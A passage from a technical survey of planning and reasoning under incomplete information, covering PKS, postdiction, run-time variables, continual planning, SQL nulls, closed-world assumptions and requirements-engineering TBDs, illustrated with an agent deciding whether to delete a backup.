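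Son and Baral describe stronger versions that reason by cases. Before each action, one version fills in the unknown facts in every possible way, applies the action to each case and keeps only the facts that are the same in every result. This isn't enough for the server problem, even if a single fact represents the location, with "not on A" meaning "on B". After the first restore, the planner again records "restored" as unknown, and so loses the information that the restore can only have failed if the records are on B. Another version follows each case through a whole run of ordinary actions and can prove that the plan works. But with ten unknown facts it has to follow 1,024 cases, and it still loses the links between facts at each sensing action.

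The approximation is *sound*, meaning that any plan it finds to work does work in every possible world. Its only errors are to miss some plans that would work. In *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states*, Tuan, Baral and Son accept that they "will miss certain plans" in return for lower complexity. Tu and colleagues found that this was not really a problem on the standard benchmarks. That is only modest reassurance about real tasks, where either/or knowledge is common. For example, a missing file is usually in one of a few likely places.

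### The four databases of PKS

*A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing* (Petrick and Bacchus, 2002) describes PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), a planner that stores some of this either/or knowledge. PKS keeps four databases and treats every action as a set of changes to them.

| Database | Contents | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| $K_f$ | Facts known to be true or false, and known values | The backup is five years old |
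| $K_w$ | Facts the agent will know to be true or false by this point in the plan | Another copy exists (after the scan) |
| $K_v$ | Quantities whose value the agent will know by this point | The retention period (after asking) |
| $K_x$ | Lists of facts of which exactly one is true | The records are on server A; they are on server B |

$K_w$ and $K_v$ contain what the agent could find out. If the planner adds the scan to a plan, it puts "another copy exists" in $K_w$ to record that, after the scan, the agent will know whether another copy exists. PKS may branch only on facts in $K_w$, so the agent will always know which branch to take when it gets there. To add a branch, the planner makes two copies of the databases, moves the fact to $K_f$ as true in one and false in the other, and continues planning from both.

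With $K_x$, PKS can plan to look on server A and restore from there if it finds the records. If it doesn't, it infers from $K_x$ that they must be on server B. It still can't prove that restoring from both without looking would work, because it doesn't reason by cases. This hardly matters if the agent can easily look, but it does matter if the agent is allowed to restore from the servers but not to list their contents. PKS also can't store an ordinary "or", as when the records are on at least one server and perhaps on both.

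PKS has no database for open questions, but it can still reason about them. A question is open if the databases PKS does have don't settle it. In one of Petrick and Bacchus's examples, inspecting an object has the precondition that the agent does not already know whether the object is broken, so the planner never needlessly repeats an inspection.

Planners can need far less computation if they represent what the agent knows instead of tracking possible worlds. In a standard puzzle, one of several packages contains a bomb, and the agent can make a package safe by dunking it in a toilet. Each dunk clogs the toilet until the agent flushes it, and in the hardest version the agent doesn't initially know which toilets are clogged. With 60 toilets, a planner that tracks possible worlds must represent more than $2^{60}$ of them. PKS solved the puzzle with 100 packages and 60 toilets in under 12 seconds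 on a 450 MHz computer. The only way to know that a package is safe is to dunk it, and the only way to know that a toilet is clear is to flush it, so PKS could plan without representing the bomb's possible locations.

Petrick and Bacchus accept that this comparison is not entirely fair, because their description of the puzzle leaves out distinctions that other planners have to track. They reply that PKS produces the same plans. That is reasonable, but it means part of the saving came from the people who wrote the description and saw which distinctions didn't matter.

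Petrick and Bacchus's experiment with a safe shows how much an agent gains by using what it has learned. PKS had to plan how to open a safe, given a list of possible combinations. With 100 combinations, it took 863 seconds and produced long plans full of pointless dialling. They added two preconditions to the dialling action. The agent cannot dial if it already knows whether the safe is open, so the plan has to branch on the result of each attempt before trying again. It also cannot dial a combination that it knows to be wrong. With these preconditions, the planning time fell to 0.34 seconds.

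### Inferring what a test has shown

PKS stores facts separately, so it has trouble with Moore's litmus paper example, where the conclusion depends on a link between two facts. Similarly, if an agent drops a box that may be fragile, the box is now broken if it was fragile and intact if it wasn't, but PKS can't store that connection. In the 2002 version, someone had to supply a rule such as "if the agent dropped it and it is broken, it was fragile", which is the kind of stipulation Moore wanted to avoid.

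Petrick and Bacchus (2004), in *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, let PKS draw many such conclusions automatically. In their example, an agent pours an unidentified liquid on a healthy lawn and then looks at the lawn. PKS works through both possible results. If the lawn is dead, only pouring a poisonous liquid could have killed it, so the liquid is poisonous. If the lawn is alive, the liquid is harmless. PKS can therefore determine before the agent acts that the plan will reveal whether the liquid is poisonous, although no single action senses poison.

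This reasoning, called postdiction, assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions do and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime. Petrick and Bacchus warn that the second assumption needs care when other agents are around. It is often false on a company's servers. If the backup agent clears some temporary files and sees the free space rise by 40 gigabytes, another program may have freed most of that space.

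### A conditional plan with a run-time variable

A branch for each answer is manageable when the question is yes or no, but a question like "How long must the company keep these records?" could have dozens of answers. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, a planning language with *run-time variables*, which stand for values that the agent will learn only while carrying out the plan. UWL marks them with an exclamation mark. PKS can also use them, and its solution to Moore's problem of the safe has just two steps, reading the combination and then dialing it.

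For the backup, a plan with sensing actions, branches and a run-time variable could look like this:

```
scan_other_storage                    (learn whether other_copy)
if not other_copy:
    free_space_elsewhere
else:
    ask_employee(retention_period)    (learn the value !years)
    if age(backup) <= !years:
        set_reminder(created(backup) + !years)
        free_space_elsewhere
    else:
        read_job_log                  (learn whether job_succeeded)
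        if job_succeeded:
            delete(backup)
        else:
            free_space_elsewhere
```

The agent uses `!years` in a comparison and again to work out the date of a reminder. PKS allows the plan to branch on the comparison because an agent that knows two numbers also knows which is larger. The plan has four endings, although there are eight possible worlds, because the agent stops asking as soon as an answer rules out deletion. A chain of ten such questions would have 11 endings, while a plan that always asked all ten could have 1,024.

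The plan depends on each sensing action producing the knowledge listed in its description. `ask_employee` is supposed to leave the agent knowing the retention period, but the employee may be on holiday or not know it either. A more careful description would include "no useful reply" as a third outcome with its own branch. Otherwise, questions to people fit this framework, and the robotics project PACO-PLUS outlined extensions that would let PKS plan what to say in a conversation.

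Reading the log is also awkward because the log is no use before the morning, and the plan has no notion of time. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (Carreno, Petillot and Petrick, 2022) describes a planner that handles both time and missing facts. In the main example, an underwater vehicle doesn't know whether two valves are open and has to make sure they are closed. It must also recharge, which is possible only at certain times and places. A problem description for this planner includes an explicit list of unknown facts, and each sensing action specifies which fact it observes. This is closer to a list of open questions than anything in PKS. However, the planner assumes that once a fact is known, it stays known. That may be safe for a valve during one mission, but it isn't for a second copy of the records, which could be corrupt by next month.

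UWL also separated the goal of finding out whether something is true from the goal of making it true. Suppose the employee asks the agent to find out whether the backup is read-only. An agent that changed the file's permissions to read-only would know that the backup is read-only now, but not whether it was when the employee asked.

Unnecessary investigation can also use a lot of time and resources. Before an agent can scan a storage system, it may need to find the system's address, get credentials and wait for approval, each of which may need its own planning. Weld, Golden and Etzioni note in *The XII Planner* that there is no limit to the resources a redundant sensing action might use. Their planner, XII, avoids such actions by tracking where its information is already complete. It also starts carrying out its plan before the plan is finished, so it can plan later steps with real values.

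### Leaving part of the plan for later

In *continual planning*, the agent plans as far as its knowledge allows, acts, and plans again when it knows more. In *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments* (2009), Brenner and Nebel let planners leave deliberate gaps in a plan by using *assertions*, which stand in for steps the agent can't work out yet. An assertion specifies what information the agent needs and what result it will be able to achieve once it has that information. The planner can use an assertion like any other action, but the agent can't execute it. When the information arrives, the agent plans again and replaces the assertion with real steps.

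The backup agent could use the assertion "once the agent knows the retention period, it can free the space lawfully". Its plan would then be to scan, ask and free the space, with the last step left blank until the employee replies. Like an open-question record, an assertion specifies what the agent must learn and which result depends on it. It also saves the agent from planning branches it will never use.

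But an assertion helps only if the designer is right that the promise will hold. If the employee replies "ten years" and there is no space to free elsewhere, the agent is stuck, and it may already have taken steps that it can't undo. Ortiz (2000) had already described a milder form of this problem in *Open-ended planning*. Someone asks a robot to fetch a pen from a cabinet in the printer room, which is somewhere across from the conference room. The robot should head for the conference room and look for the printer room when it gets there, rather than make a plan for every office in the building. But if the cabinet is locked, the robot needs to have planned for the key before it set out, so the part of a plan that an agent postpones can affect the part it carries out first.

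Ortiz labelled the kinds of fact a planner deals with. An unrecorded fact is treated as false if it is *closed* and as unknown if it is *open*. The planner may fill in a default for *assumable* facts and may leave *postponable* ones until later. A driver going to the shops can assume the car has petrol, provided the plan includes a later check so that the agent doesn't lose track of the question.

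A single label for each kind of fact would be too crude for the backup case. The agent can put off finding out whether another copy exists while it clears temporary files, but not once it is about to delete the backup. Ortiz let the designer state preferences as generally or specifically as needed, which could cover such cases, but had only begun to implement the system and reported no tests of it.

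### Placeholders for tool results

Two systems from 2023 gave language models something like run-time variables. In ReWOO, by Xu and colleagues, a model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Each tool call has a label such as `#E1`, which later calls can use in place of a result that doesn't exist yet. The software runs the calls in order and fills in the results, then a model reads the plan and results and writes the answer. In LLMCompiler, by Kim and colleagues, the model's plan also shows which calls depend on which, so the software can run independent calls at the same time.

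ReWOO and LLMCompiler were designed mainly to save time and money, because the model doesn't have to reread a growing history after every tool call. PKS uses a run-time variable only where its action descriptions guarantee that the agent will know the value when the plan reaches that step, whereas a ReWOO placeholder stands for whatever text the tool returns. If `#E1` should be the address of a server and the tool returns "permission denied", those words go into the next call. ReWOO's plan also has no branches, so it can't include "delete the backup only if the scan finds another copy". LLMCompiler can return to the model for a new plan once results are in, which makes it more like continual planning.

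An LLM agent that chooses one action at a time doesn't need placeholders, but it also has no plan that anyone could check to confirm it will know what it needs at each step. An agent that writes short programs to call its tools can express the whole backup plan above, including the run-time variable, because programs have variables and branches.

Ordinary programming languages, however, let a program branch on a condition even when its truth is unknown. Suppose the agent writes a Python program in which `only_copy` holds the result of the scan, and the scan times out and returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". The line `if not only_copy: delete(backup)` then deletes the backup, because Python treats `None` as false in a condition. To prevent this, the delete command needs a precondition that the agent knows another copy exists. *StateWise* applies much the same rule when it blocks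 an action that depends on an unresolved record.

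## Open-world knowledge bases, null values and completeness statements

Python treats a missing result as false in a condition, and many databases and planners treat a missing record the same way, which is often reasonable. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database with no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. Anyone who looked it up would conclude that the flight doesn't connect them. Reiter called this rule the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that is neither in the database nor derivable from it counts as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a fact may be true or false.

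Applying the closed-world assumption to a database $DB$ amounts to adding a denial of every simple fact that the database does not prove:

$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Here $P$ is a property or relation, such as "connects", and $c$ stands for the things it might apply to. Reiter illustrates the difference with a database of four teachers and three students that contains four facts about who teaches whom. The query is which teachers do not teach student B. With the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers who have no entry for B. With the open-world assumption there is no answer, because a missing entry does not prove that a teacher does not teach B. The database would also need the eight facts about who does not teach whom, and in larger databases such negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones.

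Reiter says that leaving out negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether a certain teacher taught a certain student, leaving the pair out would amount to recording that the teacher did not teach the student.

### What the backup agent would conclude

Suppose the backup agent reads the company's inventory, which lists no other copy of the customer records. Under the closed-world assumption, it concludes that the backup is the only copy, so it skips the scan and drops the deletion from its plan. If an engineer made a second copy and forgot to update the inventory, the agent has left the disk full unnecessarily.

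That mistake only wastes space, but the same rule can also destroy data. Suppose a court has ordered the company to preserve these records, but nobody has entered the order in the register that the agent reads. The agent concludes that no order exists, which removes one reason not to delete the records. No single default is safe for both facts, because assuming "false" is cautious for "another copy exists" but reckless for "a court order protects these records".

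An agent that never treats anything unrecorded as false has the opposite problem. It could read the whole register of court orders and still be unable to conclude that none applies, because the register might omit one. It also couldn't conclude from a scan that there is no other copy, because the scan lists only the files it found. The agent could therefore never take a step that requires something to be absent.

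Logic programming languages such as Prolog use *negation as failure*. If a program fails to prove a statement, it treats the statement's negation as true. A rule that allows deletion if `not protected(backup)` therefore succeeds whenever the program cannot prove that the backup is protected, even if nobody has checked.

The closed-world assumption also fails on either/or knowledge. If the database contains only "the records are on server A or server B", neither "on A" nor "on B" can be proved from it. The assumption therefore treats both as false, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database made up of facts, denials and rules with a single conclusion, which covers a large class of practical databases but excludes the server example.

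Classical planners inherited the closed-world assumption. A problem written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, lists the facts that are true at the start. The planner treats every other fact as false, no matter why the person or language model that wrote the file left it out. Off and Zhang point out in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning* that such a system cannot distinguish an impossible fact from one it might confirm with more information.

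### Null values and SQL

A database can also record that a value is missing. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does this with the marker `NULL`. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of the marker. The most common include that the value exists but is unknown, that no value applies, that the data is dirty, and that someone knows the value but doesn't want to record it. An agent that reads a null may therefore be unable to tell whether there is anything to find out.

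SQL evaluates conditions with three truth values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. Any comparison with a null gives ½, and the connectives work as follows:

$$\neg p = 1 - p \qquad p \land q = \min(p, q) \qquad p \lor q = \max(p, q)$$

Suppose the inventory lists a copy whose city is null, and the agent asks for every copy that is in Leeds or not in Leeds. The copy must be one or the other, but SQL calculates

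$$\max(\tfrac{1}{2},\, 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and returns only rows that score 1, so the copy is missing from the answer. An agent that counted the copies in Leeds and the copies elsewhere, and then added the two numbers, would get a total that was too low.

SQL sometimes accepts a row when a condition evaluates to unknown. Aref and colleagues note that when SQL checks a constraint, it accepts any result that isn't false. Suppose the company keeps a table of backups scheduled for deletion, with the constraint that each backup must be older than its retention period. A backup with a null retention period passes the check because the comparison evaluates to unknown.

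### Certain answers

*Certain answers* provide a standard for judging SQL's results. A null that stands for an unknown value could have many values, and each way of filling in all the nulls gives a complete database $D'$, or a completion of $D$. The certain answers to a query $Q$ are those that appear in the result for every completion:

$$\text{certain}(Q, D) = \bigcap \{\,Q(D') : D' \text{ is a completion of } D\,\}$$

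The copy with no recorded city is either in Leeds or not in Leeds in every completion, so it is a certain answer, but SQL does not return it.

SQL can also return answers that are not certain. *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) describes a bookshop with three orders and two customers. The first customer has paid for order 1 and the second for order 2. Replacing the order number in the second payment with a null changes the results of two queries. A query for unpaid orders used to return order 3 and now returns nothing. At least one order must be unpaid, because there are three orders and only two payments, but the result is the same as if every order had been paid. A query for customers who have not placed an order used to return nobody and now returns the second customer, who may well have paid for order 2.

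*SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (Libkin, 2015) traces the invented answers to the way SQL handles subqueries. A subquery returns only the rows that are certainly true, so it discards unknown rows along with false ones. If the outer query then negates the result, both kinds count as true. Libkin's repair keeps "certainly in the answer", "certainly not" and "unknown" separate until the end. It returns only certain answers, but misses some of them.

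If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no efficient method can find all the certain answers in every case. Approximations can be fast, but the first version Guagliardo and Libkin tried ran out of memory on some queries with fewer than 1,000 rows. A later version slowed the largest group of test queries by 1% to 4% and made some queries faster, while others ran at a quarter to half their normal speed.

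The later method also produces a second list, of answers that might be true. An agent could use the two lists to find its open questions. If a copy is on the list of those possibly in Leeds but not on the list of those certainly in Leeds, then the agent may need to find out where it is. (Both lists are approximate, so some of these questions may already have an answer.)

What counts as a completion also depends on whether the world is open or closed. If completions only fill in nulls, "no other copy" is certain for a table that has no nulls and lists no second copy, but if completions may also add rows, it is never certain.

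### Nulls that share a value

An ordinary null cannot record that two unknown values are the same. In SQL, even comparing a null with itself gives unknown. Imieliński and Lipski (1984), in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, studied tables with *marked nulls*, which are variables that can appear more than once. One of their examples is a timetable that doesn't name the databases teacher but shows that the same person teaches the course on both its days. The backup agent could use marked nulls in its own inventory:

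| Data | Server | Last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | $x$ | 3 May |
| Invoices | $x$ | $z$ |
| Payroll files | $y$ | 9 May |

The agent doesn't know which server holds the customer records, but the same server holds the invoices, so finding one would tell it where the other was. The payroll files may be on that server or on another. (A run-time variable such as `!years` is a similar device in a plan.)

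Imieliński and Lipski proved that for queries without negation, a database can treat these variables as ordinary values and still get the right answers. For more complicated cases, they added a column of conditions. In their example, nails come from either Smith in London or Brown in New York, but not both. The table stores this as one row with the condition $x = \text{Smith}$ and another with $x \neq \text{Smith}$. Such conditions could also store "the records are on server A or server B", but they considered these tables mainly of theoretical interest.

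Aref and colleagues propose removing nulls from query languages. They would split each table so that every fact has its own row, and a copy with an unknown city would have no row in the table of cities. Two-valued logic then works, and they report that it gives the same results as SQL's logic on over 99% of the queries in two standard benchmarks. This removes the paradoxes, but an agent still has to decide what the missing row means.

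### "Unknown value" and "no value"

Wikidata, the collaborative knowledge base linked to Wikipedia, separates two of the meanings that SQL combines. According to Wikidata's glossary, a claim can have an ordinary value or one of two special cases, "no value" and "unknown value". A claim can also be missing altogether. If the company recorded the end of each retention period this way, the backup agent could respond differently to each entry:

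| Entry for the end of the retention period | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The date is known | Compare it with today's date |
| Unknown value | There is an end date, but it isn't recorded | Ask for the date |
| No value | The period never ends | Keep the backup |
| No entry | Nobody has recorded whether it ends | Ask whether it ends, and when |

People find the distinction hard to apply. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track their work, one contributor proposed a check to stop editors from entering "no value" for a date of birth, since everybody was born at some time. Another replied that "no value" might suit fictional or religious figures. Another discussion there was about whether "unknown value" should be called "some value", the term in Wikidata's full data model. "Some value" is more accurate for an agent's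 purposes, because the employee may know a date that the database lacks.

*Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) cites a proof by Franconi and Tessaris that SQL answers queries exactly as if a null meant that the attribute does not apply. People often use nulls for values that do exist, and SQL's answers are then unreliable.

### Declaring part of the data complete

A telephone directory shows why neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption suits a whole database. A person's entry may be missing because the directory is incomplete, so the closed-world assumption is too strict. But in an example from *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, we know that 1234567 is not Bart Delvaux's number, and the open-world assumption would leave this unknown. The paper lists several attempts at a compromise, beginning with Motro's in 1989 and including Levy's in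 1996. Levy asked when a database that is incomplete as a whole can still give a complete answer to a particular query.

Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997), in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, developed *local closed-world* statements for planning agents. The statement $\mathrm{LCW}(\varphi)$ means that for every way of filling in the variables of $\varphi$, the agent knows whether the result is true:

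$$\mathrm{LCW}(\varphi) \iff K(\varphi\theta) \lor K(\neg\varphi\theta) \ \text{ for every substitution } \theta$$

For example, an agent that has listed every PostScript file in the folder `/tex` has complete information about "$x$ is a PostScript file and $x$ is in `/tex`". If a PostScript file isn't on the list, the agent can conclude that it isn't in the folder. The agent may still not know about other kinds of files in the folder or about PostScript files elsewhere.

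With such statements, the backup agent can prove that no other copy exists. It needs a complete list of the company's storage systems and a complete search of each one. Its information about "$s$ is a storage system and $s$ holds a copy" is then also complete, so there are no copies beyond those it has found. If server C is offline during the scan, the agent can't draw this conclusion, but it has narrowed the question from whether there is another copy anywhere to whether there is one on server C.

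Completeness also lets an agent finish tasks that involve the word "all". If the employee asks it to delete all the temporary files in a folder, it needs to know when none are left. Weld and colleagues used closed-world reasoning for such goals in XII, a planner that otherwise worked in an open world.

Later work on knowledge bases took a similar approach, called the *partial-closed world assumption*, which treats everything as open except the parts declared complete. Completeness can also make nulls easier to handle. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* shows that, when a query's answers are complete, SQL's answers give the certain answers once the rows containing nulls are dropped.

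A completeness statement may be wrong or out of date. The list of storage systems could omit an engineer's laptop, and another program could put a new copy on server A an hour after the scan. An agent should therefore record who declared the data complete, when they did so, and what could make the declaration false.

Off and Zhang let the designer of a robot's planner choose an open or closed world for each predicate. The doors that connect a building's rooms rarely change, so a robot can start with a complete list of connections and treat any connection not on it as false. The designer can also limit how many answers a question has. An object can only be in one room at a time, so once the robot knows Bob's mug is in the kitchen, it knows the mug is not in the office.

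### Stating that something is unknown

Moore, who analysed the safe and litmus paper examples, also devised *autoepistemic logic*, in which an agent can reason about what it doesn't believe. The formula $\Box\varphi$ means that the agent believes $\varphi$. If $c$ stands for "another copy exists", the agent can state that the question is open:

$$\neg\Box c \land \neg\Box\neg c$$

A rule can use this formula as its condition, so that the agent scans the other storage if and only if the question is open. Under negation as failure, a program would conclude $\neg c$ from the first half of the formula.

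The logic can also express completeness. Moore's example was that he believed he had no older brother because he would know if he had one. For the backup agent, let $h$ stand for "a court order protects these records". If the legal department always tells the agent about such orders, then $h \rightarrow \Box h$. An agent with no belief in an order can conclude that there isn't one, and it will withdraw that conclusion if it hears of one later. Stating the assumption about the legal department as a premise lets people inspect and question it.

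To work out what an agent does not believe, the logic has to consider its beliefs as a whole. A set of beliefs $T$ is a *stable expansion* of the premises $A$ if

$$T = \{\psi : A \cup \{\Box\varphi : \varphi \in T\} \cup \{\neg\Box\varphi : \varphi \notin T\} \models \psi\}$$

In other words, $T$ contains exactly what follows from the premises together with a correct account of what is and isn't in $T$.

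Some premises have more than one stable expansion. Suppose the agent's only premise is $\Box c \rightarrow c$, which means that if it believes another copy exists, then one does. In one expansion, it has no belief about the copy. In the other, it believes that the copy exists, and its only justification is that this belief, together with the premise, implies that the copy exists. An agent makes the same mistake if it writes a guess in its notes and later treats the note as evidence. Stricter versions of the logic rule out beliefs that support only themselves.

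### Objects the agent has not found yet

All of this can still leave an agent with a fixed list of objects. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, treated this as a separate assumption, *domain closure*, under which the only individuals that exist are those in the database. A planner could allow for unknown facts about servers A, B and C but be unable to consider that a server D might exist.

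Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, dropped this assumption for a search-and-rescue robot. The robot has to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline, and on the way it learns that there may be injured people in rooms it hasn't discovered yet. They introduced the *open-world quantified goal*, which tells the planner what kind of object might turn up and what to do if it does:

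| Part of the goal | In the rescue task |
|---|---|
| Where to look | Every room |
| What to look for | A person |
| When to stop looking | Once the robot has looked for people in that room |
| What would be true of the object | The person is injured and in that room |
| What to achieve | Report the person's location, for a reward of 100 |

When the robot detects a doorway, the software adds a room to the planner's map and a placeholder for an injured person inside it. The planner, which still assumes a closed world, can then plan to enter the room and report the person. It sends the robot only the steps up to the point where the robot looks. The software then removes the placeholder, and the planner continues with what the robot found. The condition for stopping the search works as a local completeness statement, because once it is met the planner applies the closed-world assumption to the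 room.

The robot made 16 runs through a corridor with three rooms, where coloured boxes stood in for people. The first room had an injured person, the second a healthy person and the third nobody. With a short deadline, the robot had time for only one room. After that room, it had no workable plan left if reporting every injured person was compulsory, but went on to the end of the corridor if reporting was optional. With a longer deadline, it entered all three rooms, except in the two runs where reporting was optional and earned no reward. These runs show that the parts work together, but the test is too small to show much about how well the robot would do in a real building.

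The method optimistically plans as though there were an injured person behind every door. Suppose entering a room costs 30 and only one room in five has an injured person. The expected reward is 20, so the robot should walk past, but the planner uses the full reward of 100 and sends it in. Talamadupula and colleagues note that a planner could calculate the expected benefit instead if it had probabilities for what is in each room.

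PSIPLAN, described in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, can represent incomplete knowledge even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite. It updates that knowledge after an action without going through the possible worlds.

### Working out which facts are missing

In these systems, someone usually has to tell the planner what it might need to find out. Off and Zhang's planner works this out from the conditions its actions require. It breaks a task into smaller tasks and plans in the usual way as long as it has enough information. If it can't prove that any available step is possible, it looks for sets of missing facts that would make one possible.

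Suppose the robot needs a red mug. It knows only that Bob's mug exists and is in the kitchen. The planner finds two sets of facts that would satisfy the requirement:

$$\{\text{Bob's mug is red}\} \qquad \{X \text{ is a mug},\ X \text{ is red}\}$$

The first concerns an object that the robot knows about, and the second an object that it may not have found yet. The planner rules out facts that would contradict known facts. For example, if it needed Bob's mug to be in the office, it would not look for evidence of this, because the mug is already known to be in the kitchen.

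The planner then chooses where to get the missing facts. Each information source, such as a camera or a person, is described by the facts it can supply and the estimated effort of querying it. The robot gets the information and continues planning. By default, though, the planner assumes there could always be another mug, so the designer has to use closed predicates or limit the number of answers to stop some searches from running forever.

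An agent may have to find out one fact before it can find out another. Off (2013), in *Hierarchical Plan-based Robot Control in Open-Ended Environments*, considers a robot that must bring Bob his mug and knows only that the mug is somewhere in the kitchen. The robot has to enter the kitchen to find the mug, but it doesn't know whether the kitchen door is open, so it has to check the door first. Off says that earlier planners that alternated between planning and acting usually couldn't handle such dependencies. In tests with a physical robot and in simulation, Off's system could carry out tasks without any advance knowledge of the parts of the environment that change.

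A planner of this kind could produce the backup agent's three open questions by itself if the delete action required that another copy exists, that the retention period is over and that tonight's job has succeeded. It would not produce the question of whether the backup contains the only key to some encrypted archives unless someone had added a requirement about this to the action.

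## How requirements engineers record and close open issues

Requirements engineers write the specification that customers and developers agree on before anyone builds a system, and they often have to write a requirement before they know all of it. They write "to be determined" (TBD) in place of a value nobody has yet, and "to be resolved" (TBR) after a value that is only an estimate. *Cost Optimization in Requirements Management for Space Systems* (Katz, 2021) gives a sample requirement that uses both. A power system must supply a heating element with 28 volts, plus or minus 0.5 volts (TBR), within TBD seconds of receiving a signal.

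Katz calls these entries known unknowns. If the voltage changes again after the team has closed its TBR, Katz counts the new change as an unknown unknown.

### What goes with a TBD

The engineering association IEEE (1998) set out the classic rule in IEEE 830, its guide to software specifications, that a specification containing a TBD ("to be determined") is not complete. IEEE accepts that a TBD is "occasionally necessary", but the writer should then state why the answer is still unknown, what must be done to find it, who is responsible for finding it, and when it is due.

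IEEE has since withdrawn the guide. Its successor is the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, according to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023). ISO (2018) published the current edition and confirmed it in April 2025, and an ISO committee is reviewing a draft of the next one. The 2011 edition had a stricter test of completeness: a complete set of requirements contains no TBD or TBR entries. Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues adapt this test for systems engineers in *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*. But the standard allows a team several rounds to resolve the entries, within a time frame that depends on the risks and on what else is waiting. Its definition of completeness does not require each entry to have an owner.

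The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* advises engineers to use a best estimate marked "to be resolved" (TBR) where possible, instead of leaving a value "to be determined" (TBD). Each estimate needs a rationale and a note of what must be done to settle it, by whom and by when. Engineers also keep a complete list of TBDs and TBRs with the requirements.

An estimate lets other people keep working, since an engineer can size a battery for 28 volts but not for TBD volts. Katz quotes a textbook in which Forsberg and colleagues explain that nobody can price or schedule a TBD, but a team can usually allow for the rough effect of a TBR. They compare unresolved requirements to liens on the project. A customer who promises a value by a certain date and misses the deadline may have to pay compensation.

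How far an estimate is good enough depends on the step that uses it. The backup agent could use "seven years (TBR)" to forecast how much disk space the company will need, because it can redo a forecast. It shouldn't use the same figure to delete anything. For the deletion it needs a proper entry, which might look like this:

*BK-1: The backup system shall keep customer records for at least TBD years (TBD-1).*

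| Field | Entry for TBD-1 |
|---|---|
| Why it is open | The agent can't find the retention rules in any file it can read |
| What would close it | A written policy, or a reply from the legal department |
| Who must close it | The employee who asked for the deletion |
| By when | Noon on Friday, when the disk will be nearly full |
| What waits for it | Deleting the backup |
| If nobody answers in time | Keep the backup and free space elsewhere |

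The person responsible for an issue doesn't have to know the answer. Here the legal department knows it, and the employee's job is to get it from them. A record that lists only who can answer doesn't show who is responsible for getting the answer. IEEE and NASA don't ask for the last row, but an agent that works unattended needs it, because otherwise the agent could have no instructions once the deadline passes.

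Writers can also leave a gap without marking it. "The system shall keep backups for an appropriate period" is missing the same number as BK-1, but a search for TBDs won't find the gap. In its checklist, NASA tells reviewers to look for phrases such as "as appropriate", and IEEE rejects "works well" because nobody can check it. Gaps also spread from one document to another. MSE's *issues from sys codr review of 2018*, part of the issue tracker for a planned telescope in Hawaii, lists unconfirmed higher-level requirements as one reason entries in a lower-level document might be unconfirmed.

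### Issues, positions and arguments

An open issue needs only an owner and a deadline when someone can look up the answer, but many issues are open because people disagree about what to do. Rittel and Kunz designed the *issue-based information system* (IBIS) for such disagreements in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). They intended it for planners and political decision-makers, not software teams.

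In an IBIS, an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports a position or objects to it. The system stores each one as a separate object with links to the others. If the company were arguing about who should approve deletions, part of the network could look like this:

```
Issue: Who should approve the deletion of an old backup?
  Position: The agent, once its checks have passed
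    For:     Staff are slow to reply, and the disk fills up
    Against: A backup may hold something nobody thought to check for
      Issue: Do any old backups contain encryption keys?
  Position: An employee, every time
    For:     An employee may know about the keys
    Against: People who approve fifty requests a day stop reading them
```

One argument here has raised a new, factual issue. If the agent searches the old backups and finds no keys, the argument against the first position weakens, and the links show which decision to revisit. A TBD entry would have recorded that the approval rule was open, but not the arguments for and against each position. An IBIS also keeps rejected positions, so a team that reopens an issue doesn't have to start over.

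IBIS has no rule for choosing between positions, so people have to decide. They also have to classify remarks made in meetings as positions, arguments or new issues. That is a lot of work for a busy team, though a language model could do some of it.

### Reasoning about a design that is still open

A team can often establish some properties of a system before settling its design. Famelis, Salay and Chechik showed how in *Partial Models* (2012). The engineer marks the undecided elements of a design as optional and writes a logical formula for the allowed combinations. This *partial model* represents every design that satisfies the formula.

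Suppose the company wants a routine that deletes old backups, and three steps are undecided. $V$ verifies that another copy exists, $A$ asks an employee for approval, and $D$ delays the deletion by 48 hours. The company has agreed that the routine needs verification or approval (or both), and that a deletion without approval must have the delay:

$$\Phi = (V \lor A) \land (A \lor D)$$

The three optional steps (approval, verification and the delay) give eight combinations, and five of them satisfy $\Phi$. These are the four that include approval and the one that has verification and the delay without approval. A property of the routine is true if it holds in all five combinations, false if it holds in none, and undecided otherwise.

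| Property | Formula | Designs where it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification or approval comes before every deletion | $V \lor A$ | 5 of 5 | True |
| The routine can delete at once without approval | $\neg A \land \neg D$ | 0 of 5 | False |
| Every deletion waits 48 hours | $D$ | 3 of 5 | Undecided |

SQL's three-valued logic would leave the first row undecided, because it loses the link between $V$ and $A$ that the formula preserves.

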